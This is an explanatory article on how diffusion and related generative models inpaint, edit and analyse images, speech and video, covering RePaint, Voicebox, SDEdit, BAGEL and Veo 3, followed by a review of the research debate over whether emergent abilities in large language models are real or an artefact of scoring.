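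Lugmayr, Danelljan and colleagues (2022), in *RePaint*, used this property to inpaint with diffusion models that had never trained on a masked picture. Let m be 1 for the pixels to keep and 0 for those in the hole. Each step from t to t − 1 then has three parts:

known = √aₜ₋₁ · original + √(1 − aₜ₋₁) · fresh noise

generated = the result of one ordinary denoising step from xₜ

xₜ₋₁ = m · known + (1 − m) · generated

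The network trained only on pictures that were equally noisy all over, so the software adds noise to the known part to match the noise in the hole. The added noise falls to zero by the last step, so the finished picture keeps the original pixels outside the hole.

Used alone, this procedure leaves visible mismatches. In one test on a photograph of a dog, it filled the hole with fur that had the right texture but made no sense as part of the animal. The mismatches arise because the software draws each noisy copy of the known region without regard to what the model has put in the hole. The network makes the two match better, but the software then pastes in another copy and the mismatch returns. Later denoising steps can change the picture only slightly, so they can't repair a large mistake.

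RePaint addresses this by adding enough noise to the whole picture, after combining the two regions, to return it from step t − 1 to step t, then denoising it again. Some of what the model drew survives the added noise, and this time the network can adjust it to the known pixels. RePaint repeats this several times. Jumping back ten steps at a time works better than jumping back one, which tended to give blurry results.

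Extra computation alone does not explain the improvement from repeated re-noising. On 32 test pictures, the plain method scored 0.168 on a measure of visual difference from the original, where lower is better. With four times the computation, smaller denoising steps lowered the score to 0.161, while repeated re-noising lowered it to 0.134.

Lugmayr and colleagues also compared RePaint with systems that other researchers had trained specifically for inpainting. When the mask removed every second row of pixels, or left only one pixel in four, people judged RePaint's picture more realistic in 73% to 99% of comparisons. The specialised systems had learned to fill certain shapes of hole and often failed on others, much like the language model that could fill only whole lines. With broad brush-stroke masks on varied photographs, the best-known of these systems produced pixels closer to the original,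 but people still preferred RePaint 58% of the time. The two results can differ because a score based on distance from the original counts a convincing picture of something else as an error.

RePaint is slow. *Score-based diffusion models for accurate crystal-structure inpainting and reconstruction of hydrogen positions* (2026) gives a typical setting in which it needs 961 denoising steps instead of 200. Scientists may accept the slower speed when they have an unusual gap to fill. For example, *Statistical validation of calorimeter inpainting with generative diffusion priors* (2026) describes the same algorithm for filling in dead regions of a calorimeter, an instrument that measures the energy of particles.

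Lugmayr and colleagues suggested using RePaint to protect privacy by replacing the faces of people photographed at public events with artificial ones. But the user chooses which part of the photo to replace, and can select a person's clothes as easily as a face.

### Conditioning by formula or by further training

A more general method starts from the *score*, the gradient of the log probability of a noisy picture. It gives the direction in which to change the pixels to make the picture more probable most quickly. A diffusion model's noise predictions provide it after a simple rescaling. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, showed how to add a condition y, such as "this is a horse":

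∇ log pₜ(x | y) = ∇ log pₜ(x) + ∇ log pₜ(y | x)

This is Bayes' rule after taking logarithms. The term for p(y) disappears because it doesn't depend on the picture. The first term on the right pulls the picture towards anything realistic, and the existing model supplies it. The second pulls the picture towards the condition and must come from another source. For classes such as horses and cars, the team trained a separate classifier on noisy pictures and used its gradient to steer a generator trained without labels. They could also colour black-and-white photographs without retraining the generator, by treating brightness as the known part of the picture and colour as the missing part.

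For inpainting, the condition is the clean surroundings of the hole, and the second term generally cannot be computed exactly. The network has learned how the parts of an equally noisy picture fit together, but the formula requires the relationship between a noisy hole and a clean photograph. Song and colleagues therefore replaced the clean surroundings with a randomly noised copy, as RePaint also does at each step. This masking procedure approximates the correct rule by treating the noisy copy as if it revealed as much about the hole as the clean surroundings do.

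That is nearly true when there is little noise. When there is a lot, the noise hides most of the photograph in the copy, but Song and colleagues argue that these errors matter less because they come early in the process. The dog example suggests that early errors can still do damage, because if the model starts to draw the wrong thing while the surroundings are barely visible, later steps have little room to correct it.

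Developers can avoid the approximation by training a network for the task. They hide random parts of the training pictures and give the network the masked picture and the mask, alongside the noisy picture it has to clean up. The network then learns p(missing | known) directly. It receives the clean surroundings from the first step and needs no re-noising. This method requires another round of training, and results may be weaker on masks unlike those in the training set. Lugmayr and colleagues name GLIDE and Palette as early diffusion models trained to take a picture as input.

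| Method | Extra training | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pasting in a noised copy | None | Mismatches between the hole and its surroundings |
| RePaint | None | Many more denoising steps |
| Score formula with a separate classifier | A classifier for noisy pictures | Needs a usable gradient for each kind of condition |
| Fine-tuning on masked pictures | The generator itself | May depend on the masks used in training |

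Companies seldom disclose how their current photo editors work, so it is hard to say which method is most common. Stability AI fine-tuned the inpainting version of its open model Stable Diffusion 2 on masked pictures in 2022, and companies whose customers want fast results have a reason to do the same. If most editors now work this way, their inpainting is a deliberate product feature. RePaint remains better evidence that a generator can inpaint without being trained to.

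### Voicebox and speech

Meta trained a speech generator, *Voicebox* (Le, Vyas et al., 2023), to fill gaps in recordings. It trained one version on 60,000 hours of English audiobooks and another on 50,000 hours in six languages. Meta hid at least 70% of each recording, and the model had to generate the missing speech from the full transcript and whatever audio remained. The model used flow matching, a relative of diffusion that turns noise into speech along straighter paths. The recordings had no labels for speaker, emotion or background noise, so the model had to infer these from the surrounding sound.

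Several audio tasks could then be done by filling in blanks. To change a word, an editor corrects the transcript and blanks out the old word in the recording. To remove a dog's bark, the editor blanks out the seconds when the dog barks. To copy a voice, software places a short recording of the speaker in front of a long blank and adds the new words to the transcript. The model fills the blank as though the same person had gone on talking.

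Given a three-second sample of a stranger's voice, Voicebox's English model produced speech in which a transcription program got 1.9% of words wrong, compared with 5.9% for VALL-E, the best earlier system, and 2.2% for real recordings. Listeners rated similarity to the sample on a five-point scale, giving Voicebox 3.71 and genuine recordings of the same speaker 4.01. The multilingual model could also take a sample in one language and produce speech in the same voice in another, although no training clip contained a person speaking two languages.

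In the noise test, the researchers covered half of each recording with noise ten times as powerful as the speech. The transcription program then got 41.2% of the words wrong. The error rate fell to 32.5% when a purpose-built noise remover cleaned the recordings first, and to 2.0% when Voicebox replaced the noisy parts. The comparison favors Voicebox, which was given the transcript and the location of the noise, while the noise remover was given neither. Voicebox can't remove a steady hum that runs through a whole recording, because that leaves no clean audio to work from. It also fills the gaps with new speech in the speaker's voice, which would matter a lot if the recording were evidence in court.

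Le and colleagues developed these abilities deliberately. They chose gap-filling because they expected it to cover many tasks, and they cited the same argument about p(missing data | context) that applies to text and pictures. But this choice left them with no obvious way to allow only the harmless uses. The model must infer a person's voice from the surrounding audio both to repair one word and to make that person appear to say something new. The two uses differ in the length of the gap and in who wrote the transcript.

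Le and colleagues hoped the technology would restore the voices of people who had lost them to illness or surgery. But Meta released neither the model nor its code, and Meta AI's *Introducing Voicebox* (16 June 2023) gave "the potential risks of misuse" as the reason. The company shared audio samples and the research paper instead. The Independent noted that Meta had not named specific harms, and said others had warned of harms such as scam calls and fake news videos.

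As a further precaution, the researchers built a detector, which Meta AI called "highly effective". It separated Voicebox's output from original recordings without error. However, it could just as easily separate original recordings from real speech that had only passed through the program Voicebox uses to turn its output into sound, so it was probably detecting traces of that program. When the researchers put the real speech through the same program, accuracy fell to 91% for clips in which Voicebox had generated 90% of the speech, and to 70% for clips in which it had generated 30%. They attributed part of the drop to averaging the detector's output over the whole clip, which lets the genuine parts outweigh the fake ones. This averaging makes it harder to detect a forgery that changes only a few words in a real recording.

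Although Voicebox stayed private, other researchers published a model trained on the same task sixteen months later. *F5-TTS* (2024) reports that this model, trained on public data, produces natural speech and closely imitates speakers. *Cross-Lingual F5-TTS* (2025) describes the task as predicting masked speech from the surrounding audio and the text. The best released version of F5-TTS has 336 million parameters, about as many as Voicebox's main network. *Selective Classifier-free Guidance for Zero-shot Text-to-speech* (2025) lists F5-TTS as an open-weight model that takes a clip of the voice to be cloned. By September 2026, *AuK Technical Report* (2026) had presented another open-source model, which both generates and edits speech.

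## How image and video generators learn to edit, restyle and analyse pictures

Unlike filling a hole in a picture, restyling changes nearly every pixel. The subject must stay recognisable, so a model needs some way to separate it from the style. DALL·E showed in 2021 that a generator could learn a rough version of this skill from captioned pictures.

Ramesh and colleagues gave DALL·E the top 15 rows of image tokens from a photograph of a cat, with a caption asking for a sketch of the same cat underneath. The model filled in the remaining 17 rows with a sketch of a similar-looking cat. With other captions, it could recolour the animal, turn the picture grey or upside down, or put the cat on a postage stamp or a phone case. The researchers took the recolouring as a sign of rudimentary object segmentation, because changing only the animal's colour requires some way of telling the cat from its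 background.

The missing part of the picture came at the end, which made it easy for the model to fill in. The model estimated p(lower half | caption, upper half), and under that caption the most likely lower half is a sketch of the same cat. Its 250 million training pictures may well have included drawing tutorials, before-and-after photographs and other images with two related halves, which would have trained it on this kind of prediction.

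OpenAI compared this ability of DALL·E's to GPT-3's ability to translate a sentence on request. The results were unreliable, and OpenAI published the better ones. For each caption, it generated 512 pictures and used a second network to rank them by how well they matched the caption. It also found that when a caption described several objects, rewording it without changing its meaning often made DALL·E fail.

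Before DALL·E, this kind of editing took purpose-built systems. *SDEdit* (Meng, He and colleagues, 2021) describes two common designs, both based on generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to produce pictures that a second network can't tell from real ones. In one, developers trained the network on originals and edited versions, so each kind of edit, such as turning photographs into sketches or day into night, needed a new dataset and model. In the other, software searched for the internal code from which an existing GAN would reproduce the user's photograph, then altered that code. Developers had to design a loss function by hand for each kind of edit, and sometimes no code reproduced the photograph faithfully.

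### Restyling with a measured amount of noise

A diffusion model can restyle a picture without any of this. Meng and colleagues added noise to the user's picture, as in training, and started the model from the result, partway through the denoising process. The model then removed the noise as it would from one of its own half-finished pictures.

This works because noise hides small features before large ones. Averaging n pixels reduces independent noise by a factor of √n, so the average colour of a 20-by-20-pixel patch has a twentieth of the noise of a single pixel. Noise that hides a brush mark can therefore leave the position and colour of a bed visible. The network replaces the hidden detail with new detail of the kind found in its training pictures. In one test, it turned coarse coloured strokes into realistic bedrooms.

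The user sets the starting point, t₀, between 0 and 1. At 0 the picture comes back unchanged, and at 1 the model ignores it and draws something at random. In between, more noise makes the result more realistic and less faithful to the original. Meng and colleagues found that values from 0.3 to 0.6 worked well for most inputs. They also proved a limit on how far the result can stray, for a version of the method that adds noise without fading the picture. With probability at least 1 − δ,

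‖g − result‖² ≤ σ² (Cσ² + d + 2√(−d · log δ) − 2 log δ)

where σ² is the variance of the added noise, d is the number of values in the picture, and C is an upper limit on the squared length of the score. When σ² is small and d is large, the right-hand side is roughly σ²d, about the size of the noise itself. A small amount of noise therefore guarantees a faithful result, but not a realistic one. If the user supplies a blank white page, even the nearest realistic picture may be a long way off, and only a large t₀ will reach it.

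Paid raters found SDEdit's pictures more realistic than those of one GAN-based editor about 95% of the time. SDEdit's generators had learned from unlabelled pictures of subjects such as bedrooms and faces. They could make a crude painting look more like a photograph of a bedroom, but the user could not ask for a watercolour instead.

Image generators can follow a request for a subject in a particular style because they learn from captions, which often mention both, as in "a watercolour of a cat" or "a black-and-white photograph of a bridge". Across millions of captioned pictures, "watercolour" goes with soft edges and washes of colour whatever the subject, and "cat" goes with whiskers and pointed ears whatever the medium. A model that has learned both associations can combine a subject and a style that rarely appeared together in its training data. OpenAI found that phrases such as "fisheye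 lens view" also gave some control over the viewpoint and lens in DALL·E's images.

A user can combine the two techniques by adding noise to a photograph of a cat until only its broad layout remains, then having a caption-trained model remove the noise under the caption "a watercolour of a cat". The caption is the condition y in the score formula for conditional generation, and it steers each denoising step towards watercolours. Stable Diffusion's image-to-image mode, available since 2022, works this way. The user has to add enough noise that the result stops looking like a photograph, but not so much that it shows a different cat. The method does not represent style separately from content, so it replaces whatever the noise hides, which can include the small facial features that make a person recognisable in a portrait.

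### The order in which BAGEL learned its skills

SDEdit requires the user to choose the noise level, and it changes the whole picture unless the user masks part of it. Newer models infer what to change from the picture and a written request. One is BAGEL, an open model from the Chinese company ByteDance that both interprets pictures and generates them. It has 14 billion parameters, of which 7 billion are active at once. It predicts text one token at a time and generates images with a method related to diffusion.

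In *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining*, Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested copies of BAGEL saved at successive points in training. For each skill, they recorded how much data the model had been trained on when it reached 85% of its best score.

| Skill | Training tokens seen |
|---|---|
| Answering questions about pictures | 0.18 trillion |
| Drawing from a caption | 0.68 trillion |
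| Ordinary editing | 2.64 trillion |
| Editing that takes knowledge or reasoning | 3.61 trillion |

A request of the last kind might ask for a statue surrounded by "the national flower of the country that invented sushi". Until it had trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens, BAGEL tended to return the picture almost unchanged for such requests. Its score on these tasks rose from 15 to 45 out of 100 after 3 trillion tokens. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, graded the edits and gave its own 78.9.

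Editing probably came late because a model must both understand a picture and draw one to edit it. Removing the input from BAGEL's picture-understanding encoder barely affected ordinary editing but lowered the score on harder edits by 16%.

The order also depends on how ByteDance trained the model. BAGEL was built from an existing language model and image encoder, so it had a head start on understanding. Partway through training, ByteDance raised the image resolution and doubled to 30% the share of data that mixes text with series of related pictures for the model to generate. The late improvement in difficult edits may therefore come as much from the new data mixture as from the extra tokens.

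Deng and colleagues call an ability "emerging" if it is absent early in training and present later. This definition compares stages in one model's training, so it doesn't measure the effect of model size. BAGEL was also deliberately trained to edit images. The team included public datasets of edited images and built 500,000 further examples with written reasoning, some of them for edits such as turning an object into a design sketch. By 2025, a developer was therefore preparing training examples for much the same task as DALL·E's cat sketch, which had surprised its developers.

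One of BAGEL's skills did go beyond its training examples. After further training on navigation through real streets, the model could also move the viewpoint through ink paintings, cartoons and video games. Deng and colleagues show selected pictures of this but give no success rate.

### Asking a video model to analyse a picture

A video generator can analyse a picture if the user describes the answer as something that happens on screen. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Veo 3 a photograph as the first frame of a video. They produced an edge map, a standard output of computer vision, by asking for the edges to turn into black outlines while the objects faded away. To get a segmentation, they asked for each object to be covered in a different flat colour. For a maze, they asked for a red circle to slide along the path to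 a green one.

The team generated 18,384 eight-second videos. They judged 62 tasks by eye and measured performance on seven more, including these four:

| Task | Veo 3, best of ten attempts | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Finding edges (score from 0 to 1) | 0.77 | 0.90 for a specialised model |
| Segmenting one to three large objects (0 to 1) | 0.74 | 0.73 for Nano Banana, Google's image editor |
| Lining up the right number of animals | 93% | 69% for ten random guesses |
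| Solving 5 by 5 mazes | 78% | 14% for Veo 2, best of ten |

Google released Veo 2 and Veo 3 about half a year apart, so the improvement on mazes was fast. But taking the best of ten attempts overstates how reliable a model is. Each picture contained between one and nine animals, so guessing the number at random would be right at least once in ten tries 69% of the time. Someone using the model also needs a way to recognise the best attempt. This is easy for a maze, where anyone can check whether the path crosses a wall, but much harder for an edge map when the correct one isn't available.

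Veo 3 could complete visual analogies in which an object changed colour or size, but did worse than chance when the object was reflected or rotated. When it had to complete a symmetrical pattern, changing the wording of the prompt shifted its success rate by up to 40 percentage points for recognisable shapes and 64 for random patterns.

For the 62 tasks judged by eye, the researchers ran each prompt 12 times and decided which videos had succeeded, with no outside judge checking their verdicts. Veo 3 sharpened a blurred picture every time. It restyled a picture of a macaw in the style of the Austrian painter Friedensreich Hundertwasser nine times out of 12, and a user could just as easily name a living artist. It coloured a black-and-white picture correctly only once. Wiedemer and colleagues count any success rate above zero as a sign of ability, so they include colouring. That standard may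 be reasonable for finding out what a model can ever do, but it is little help in judging whether anyone could rely on the model.

The video model may not have solved every task itself, because Google's service first has a language model rewrite each prompt. The researchers think this language model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. To test whether it could have solved other tasks too, they gave the images for several key tasks to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model that can read pictures. It could not reliably solve the mazes, the symmetry puzzles or a robot-navigation task, so the rewriter is unlikely to have supplied those answers. The team did not check all 62 tasks this way.

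Specialised systems still outperformed Veo 3 at edge detection and segmentation. Its edge score may understate its ability, because the model traced foliage and tyre treads that the human annotators had left out, and these counted as errors.

### Learning from examples in video models

Veo 3 worked from an instruction alone, as GPT-2 had. Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues (November 2026) asked in *Video models are in-context learners* whether newer video models could also learn from examples in the prompt, as GPT-3 did. They tested Google's Gemini Omni 1.1 and ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, which both accept reference pictures and videos alongside a written instruction.

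Their main test was a colour scramble that they invented. Each pixel has red, green and blue values r, g and b, from 0 to 255, and the rule changes them as follows:

new red = 255 − b

new green = g

new blue = (r + 128) mod 256

A pale blue sky pixel with r = 135, g = 206 and b = 235 turns bright green. Its new red value is 255 − 235 = 20, and its green stays at 206. Its new blue value would be 135 + 128 = 263, but that is over the maximum of 255, so it wraps round to 7.

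The prompt always stated this rule in words, but with no examples, Omni's pictures were about as far from the correct answer as the unaltered originals. The researchers tried 32 ways of presenting the task. They supplied examples as separate files, as tiles in a grid or as consecutive parts of a video, and asked Omni to edit, fill in, extend or generate the result. For still pictures, one example reduced the error in 31 of the 32 formats, and 28 formats had a lower error with four examples than with one. For moving video, only 20 formats had a lower error with four examples than with one. In the main still-picture test, each doubling of the number of examples cut the remaining error by about 6%.

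A single scrambled picture helped almost as much as a scrambled picture with its original beside it. A scrambled picture alone shows what scrambled nature photographs look like, with green skies and pink grass, but not which colour became which, so much of the first example's benefit may come from giving the model a look to aim for. GPT-3 had benefited similarly from its first pair of Romanian and English sentences. The slower gains from later examples would be expected if Omni was also learning the rule, but Hochlehnert and colleagues acknowledge that such a trend can't distinguish recognising a task from learning one. Pan and colleagues had separated the two for text by changing the labels in the prompt.

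The same pattern appeared when the team asked for *surface normals*, a picture in which colours show the direction each surface faces. With no examples, Omni's directions were off by 72° on average, partly because it matched colours to directions incorrectly. After the researchers corrected for this, the error was 55° without examples and 47° with one, and further examples made no difference. Specialised models are typically off by 13° to 25° on standard tests.

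Both models tracked objects through a video better when given the correct colouring of its first frame. Omni's error fell from 83% to 62%, and Seedance's from 84% to 51%. Both did better than simply copying the first frame's colouring onto every later frame, which would give an error of 77%, but worse than specialised trackers, which have an error of about 10%. Video models are also expensive for this task, at nearly $10 per minute of output for Omni and more than $40 for Seedance.

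Extra examples sometimes made the models' results worse. When the models had to show a ball rolling down a set of planks into one of three containers, errors were lowest with two or three examples. When Seedance had to animate a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule, it did best with a single example. Hochlehnert and colleagues saw models blend the layouts or movements of several examples into one. In the ball task, the researchers also put the examples and the question into one frame of fixed size, so with five examples the question got a sixth of the space. Crowding can't explain the grid result, because those examples were separate files.

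The scoring may account for another failure. When the question was a line drawing of the ball task, photorealistic examples increased Omni's errors, probably because it copied the red ball from the examples while the scoring program searched for a white one. Omni may have got the movement right in some of the videos marked wrong.

A further experiment used no written prompt, so no language model could have helped. The team tested a small version of Wan 2.1, an open-weight video model, with 1.3 billion parameters. They gave it the end of a clip and three possible continuations, which showed the same event from different camera positions. They added noise to each continuation, measured how well the model could remove it, and counted the continuation with the lowest error as the model's choice. It chose correctly 197 times out of 198. The backgrounds would have made this fairly easy, but the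 result shows that the error a generator learns to minimise can also be used to judge pictures.

### How much undisclosed training data could explain

Wiedemer and colleagues write that video models are not explicitly trained for any of the perception tasks they tested, except removing noise. Outsiders can't check this because Google has not published Veo 3's training data. Even if nobody targeted these tasks, the web has many videos that could teach them, such as photo-editing tutorials, demonstrations of computer-vision software and recordings of people solving mazes. One possible sign of this is that Veo 3 segmented objects better when asked for a green background than for a white one (0.74 against 0.66), which the researchers suggest may be due to the widespread use of green screens.

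Some of what looks like in-context learning in Omni and Seedance may be an intended feature applied to unusual pictures. Both are sold as tools that edit videos and follow reference pictures, so their developers presumably trained them to do so. For surface normals, the researchers asked for a video "in the style of" the example, which is close to an ordinary request for such a product.

The colour scramble is harder to attribute to training data. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared it with changes that the models had probably seen before. Examples didn't help Omni turn pictures grey, an operation that is almost certainly in its training data. Even without examples, Omni made much smaller errors when brightening pictures or inverting their bright areas than on the three versions of the scramble, where its results were about as bad as leaving the picture alone. This is what one would expect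 if the greyscale task was familiar and the scrambles were new. The separate steps may still have been familiar, since ordinary photo software can swap and invert colour channels. Rogers and Luccioni's objection therefore still holds in a weaker form, which is that the training data supplied the steps and the model had to combine them.

Google DeepMind researchers ran both video studies, and several worked on both. The results for ByteDance's Seedance make it less likely that the effect is specific to Google's training data, but neither company has published its models' training data.

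Retraining would show more clearly where these abilities come from. Briakou and colleagues investigated the source of PaLM's translation ability by training smaller versions of the model without bilingual text. Researchers could similarly train two small video generators, one of them without any edge maps, segmentation demonstrations or edited pictures, and compare what they can do. Hochlehnert and colleagues list the role of repeated patterns in the training data as an open question. The models could be smaller than Omni. BAGEL's developers used a version with 1.5 billion parameters to compare mixtures of training data, though they did so to choose a mixture and did not test where its editing ability came from.

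## Which abilities appear only in larger models

Larger models can learn abilities that smaller models trained on the same text do not. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens each, and only the two largest did well above chance at three-digit arithmetic. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues collected dozens of such emergent abilities, which larger models have and smaller ones lack. Scores stay near chance as the models grow, then climb well above it past some scale, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted the improvement.

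Here are some of their cases, with the scale at which each ability appeared:

| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Benefiting from step-by-step reasoning on maths problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
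| Answering exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word means the same in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

LaMDA models with up to 27 billion parameters almost always failed to unscramble a word from its letters, while larger ones began to succeed. For step-by-step reasoning, larger models began to benefit from a technique called *chain-of-thought prompting*, in which the examples in the prompt spell out the intermediate steps as well as the answer. With smaller LaMDA models, this worked no better than giving the answers alone.

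GPT-3 scored at chance on the word-meaning test in the last row of the table. Brown and colleagues suspected that its left-to-right design was the cause and suggested trying a model of similar size that reads in both directions. PaLM, at three times the size, kept the left-to-right design and passed, which shows how easy it is to read too much into a smaller model's failure.

Many abilities improved without any jump. Two of the researchers sorted 210 tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, by how performance changed with model size. Performance improved smoothly on 58 of them, including unit conversion, simple arithmetic and CoQA, the reading test used earlier on GPT-2. On another 25, performance jumped with GPT-3 or LaMDA, and on others it jumped only with PaLM. On some tasks every model stayed at chance. A task's subject did not reliably predict its group. Some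 of the first examples of emergence came from arithmetic, yet a relatively low share of the arithmetic tasks showed a jump.

### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. They start from a loss that falls smoothly as the number of parameters N rises:

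loss per token = (c / N)ᵃ

Here c and a are positive constants. The probability p that the model gets a token right is e^(−loss), which also rises smoothly. But a test of addition usually gives credit only if every digit is right. If the answer has L tokens and the errors are independent, then

chance that the whole answer is right = p^L

average number of wrong tokens = L × (1 − p)

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

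| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6% | 4 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

On a ten-token answer, raising per-token accuracy from 0.6 to 0.8 adds only about ten points to the whole-answer score, while the smaller increase from 0.9 to 0.99 adds about 55. A chart of whole-answer scores would therefore show several models failing the task and then one succeeding, even if a chart of wrong tokens showed steady progress. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the errors are not independent, so multiplying the per-token accuracies gives only a rough guide to the shape of the curve.

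Small tests make the jump in ability look sharper. A model that gets each token right half the time will get a ten-token answer entirely right about once in 1,024 attempts. On a test with 100 such questions, it has a 91% chance of scoring zero, the same score as a model without the ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, using the four versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI then offered to the public. Performance on longer answers jumped as the models got larger when they counted only perfect answers, but it improved steadily when they scored the same outputs by how many tokens needed correcting. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model sometimes got whole answers right. But they tested only four models, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next, so the experiment provides little evidence about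 models between those sizes.

They then turned to BIG-Bench, for which Wei had labelled the emergent abilities by hand. More than 92% of these abilities appeared under two scoring rules, one that requires an exact match and one that gives a multiple-choice answer either full credit or none. That figure would be more informative alongside the share of all tasks that use these rules. LaMDA's outputs were public, so the team rescored its multiple-choice tasks with the *Brier score*, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct answers, and the jumps disappeared. Chance may explain other jumps, because about 220 tasks, 40 scoring rules and 10 model families give close to 90,000 combinations in which one could appear.

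In the most direct test, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately created apparent jumps in ability in vision models, where they knew of no reports of emergent abilities. They trained small networks of increasing size to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the pictures whose error was below a fixed cutoff, the ability to reconstruct pictures seemed to appear suddenly. They got a similar effect with networks that read handwritten digits or characters by giving credit only when a network classified every item in a set correctly.

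These experiments show that a scoring rule can produce a jump by itself, but they don't show that scoring rules produced every published jump. The paper says it does not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities. Schaeffer went further, telling Stanford HAI, the university's AI research institute, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". Other scientists told Quanta Magazine that the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

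People also have good reasons to use strict scoring. If a model adds 5,432 and 3,210 and gets 9,642, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by a thousand. Counting wrong tokens is useful for predicting progress, but for someone who needs the correct sum, the model goes from useless to useful over a fairly narrow range of sizes. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best measure depends on what people want, and they knew of no research on whether human judgements of quality also have thresholds.

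### Tasks that stay at chance under smooth scoring

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. They rescored three tasks that require written answers, using measures that give partial credit, and the jumps remained. They also found that loss on six emergent tasks fell as LaMDA models grew, even while accuracy stayed at chance, so the models were improving in some way. On the three multiple-choice tasks among these, larger models gave less extreme probabilities, which raised the average log probability of right and wrong answers alike without making the models better at choosing between them. The two averages separated only at the scale where accuracy rose.

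A smooth score such as the Brier score, where lower is better, can improve even when a model hasn't gained the ability being tested. Suppose a model picks one of four options at random and gives it 100% probability. It is right a quarter of the time and scores 0. Otherwise it scores 2, so its average is 1.5. A second model that is no better at finding the answer but gives each option 25% scores 0.75, half as much, only because it is less confident. This may account for some of the smooth progress that Schaeffer and colleagues saw in LaMDA.

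Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, allowed for this effect. They trained more than 30 models, of 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and compared their scores on 12 tests with their pretraining loss. Scores on eight tests, including trivia and reading comprehension, improved from the start as loss fell. The other four tests were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of school maths problems. On these, every model stayed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2.

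The threshold remained on MMLU and C-Eval when the team measured the probability of the right answer instead of counting right answers. The Brier score improved earlier, but it didn't fall below 0.75, the score for giving every option equal probability, until loss crossed the threshold. This is the best evidence in the dispute that some jumps are more than an effect of scoring. But the team ran this check only on the two exams. The maths problems require an exact final answer after several steps, so Schaeffer's explanation could still apply to them.

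When Du and colleagues plotted scores against loss, models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters fell on the same curve. They therefore proposed defining an emergent ability as one that is absent at higher loss and present at lower loss. If developers hold the amount of training data fixed, a loss threshold implies a minimum size:

minimum parameters = N₀ × (threshold loss − L∞)^(−1/α)

L∞ is the loss that a model would approach on that amount of data as its size increased without limit, and N₀ and α are constants fitted to smaller models. With invented values of 1 billion for N₀, 0.3 for α, 1.7 for L∞ and 2.2 for the threshold, the smallest model with the ability would have about 10 billion parameters. If more training data lowered L∞ to 1.6, the ability would appear at about 5.5 billion parameters, little more than half the size, even though it still required the same loss.

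The figure of 2.2 applies only to this team's data and tokeniser, since losses on different text are not comparable. Loss may also not be the only factor, because size affected in-context learning in Xie and colleagues' small networks even when loss was the same.

### Practice with the test and examples in the prompt

MMLU is a multiple-choice test with four options per question, so a model that knows the capital of Peru can still fail if it hasn't learned to choose from a list. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) investigated how much apparent emergence comes from this kind of unfamiliarity with the task. They tested 56 models that had only been pretrained, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. For the same training compute, models from after November 2023 beat older ones by an average of 7 points on MMLU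 and 19 on GSM8K, the English maths problems that Du's team used.

Some developers of the newer models had added instructions or question-and-answer text to the pretraining data. To even out this difference, the researchers trained every model further on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests and, separately, about 600,000 maths problems. The gap between old and new models then almost disappeared.

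Practice also moved the point of emergence. The team fitted a curve that stays at chance up to some amount of training compute and then rises with its logarithm. These are the results for the older models on MMLU:

| Practice questions | Compute at which scores left chance (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.3 × 10²² |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ |

Practice lowered the threshold from roughly the scale of the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters to that of the Pythia model with 410 million. MMLU scores still rose sharply when the researchers changed the scoring rule to the Brier score. When they instead stopped listing the options and compared how probable the model found the text of each answer, progress was smoother and the newer models lost their lead, so much of that lead on MMLU was evidently skill at multiple choice.

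The explanation fits MMLU better than it fits maths. Hundreds of thousands of worked problems can teach a model maths as well as show it what the test looks like, so we can't tell from the experiment how much ability was there beforehand. The format alone also doesn't explain why Du and colleagues found that scores on RACE, a reading test, rose from the start, since its multiple-choice questions are presented in much the same way as MMLU's. They suggest that RACE is easier because the answer is in the passage. Still, a score at chance is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability if a fairly small amount of further training can bring it out.

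In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024) offer another explanation for abilities that others had called emergent, which is that models combine in-context learning with memory and knowledge of language. Many published jumps in performance came from tests with worked examples in the prompt or from models that had been through instruction tuning, and they argue that both let a model use in-context learning. After more than 1,000 experiments, they concluded that the results could be explained without a new, separate reasoning ability.

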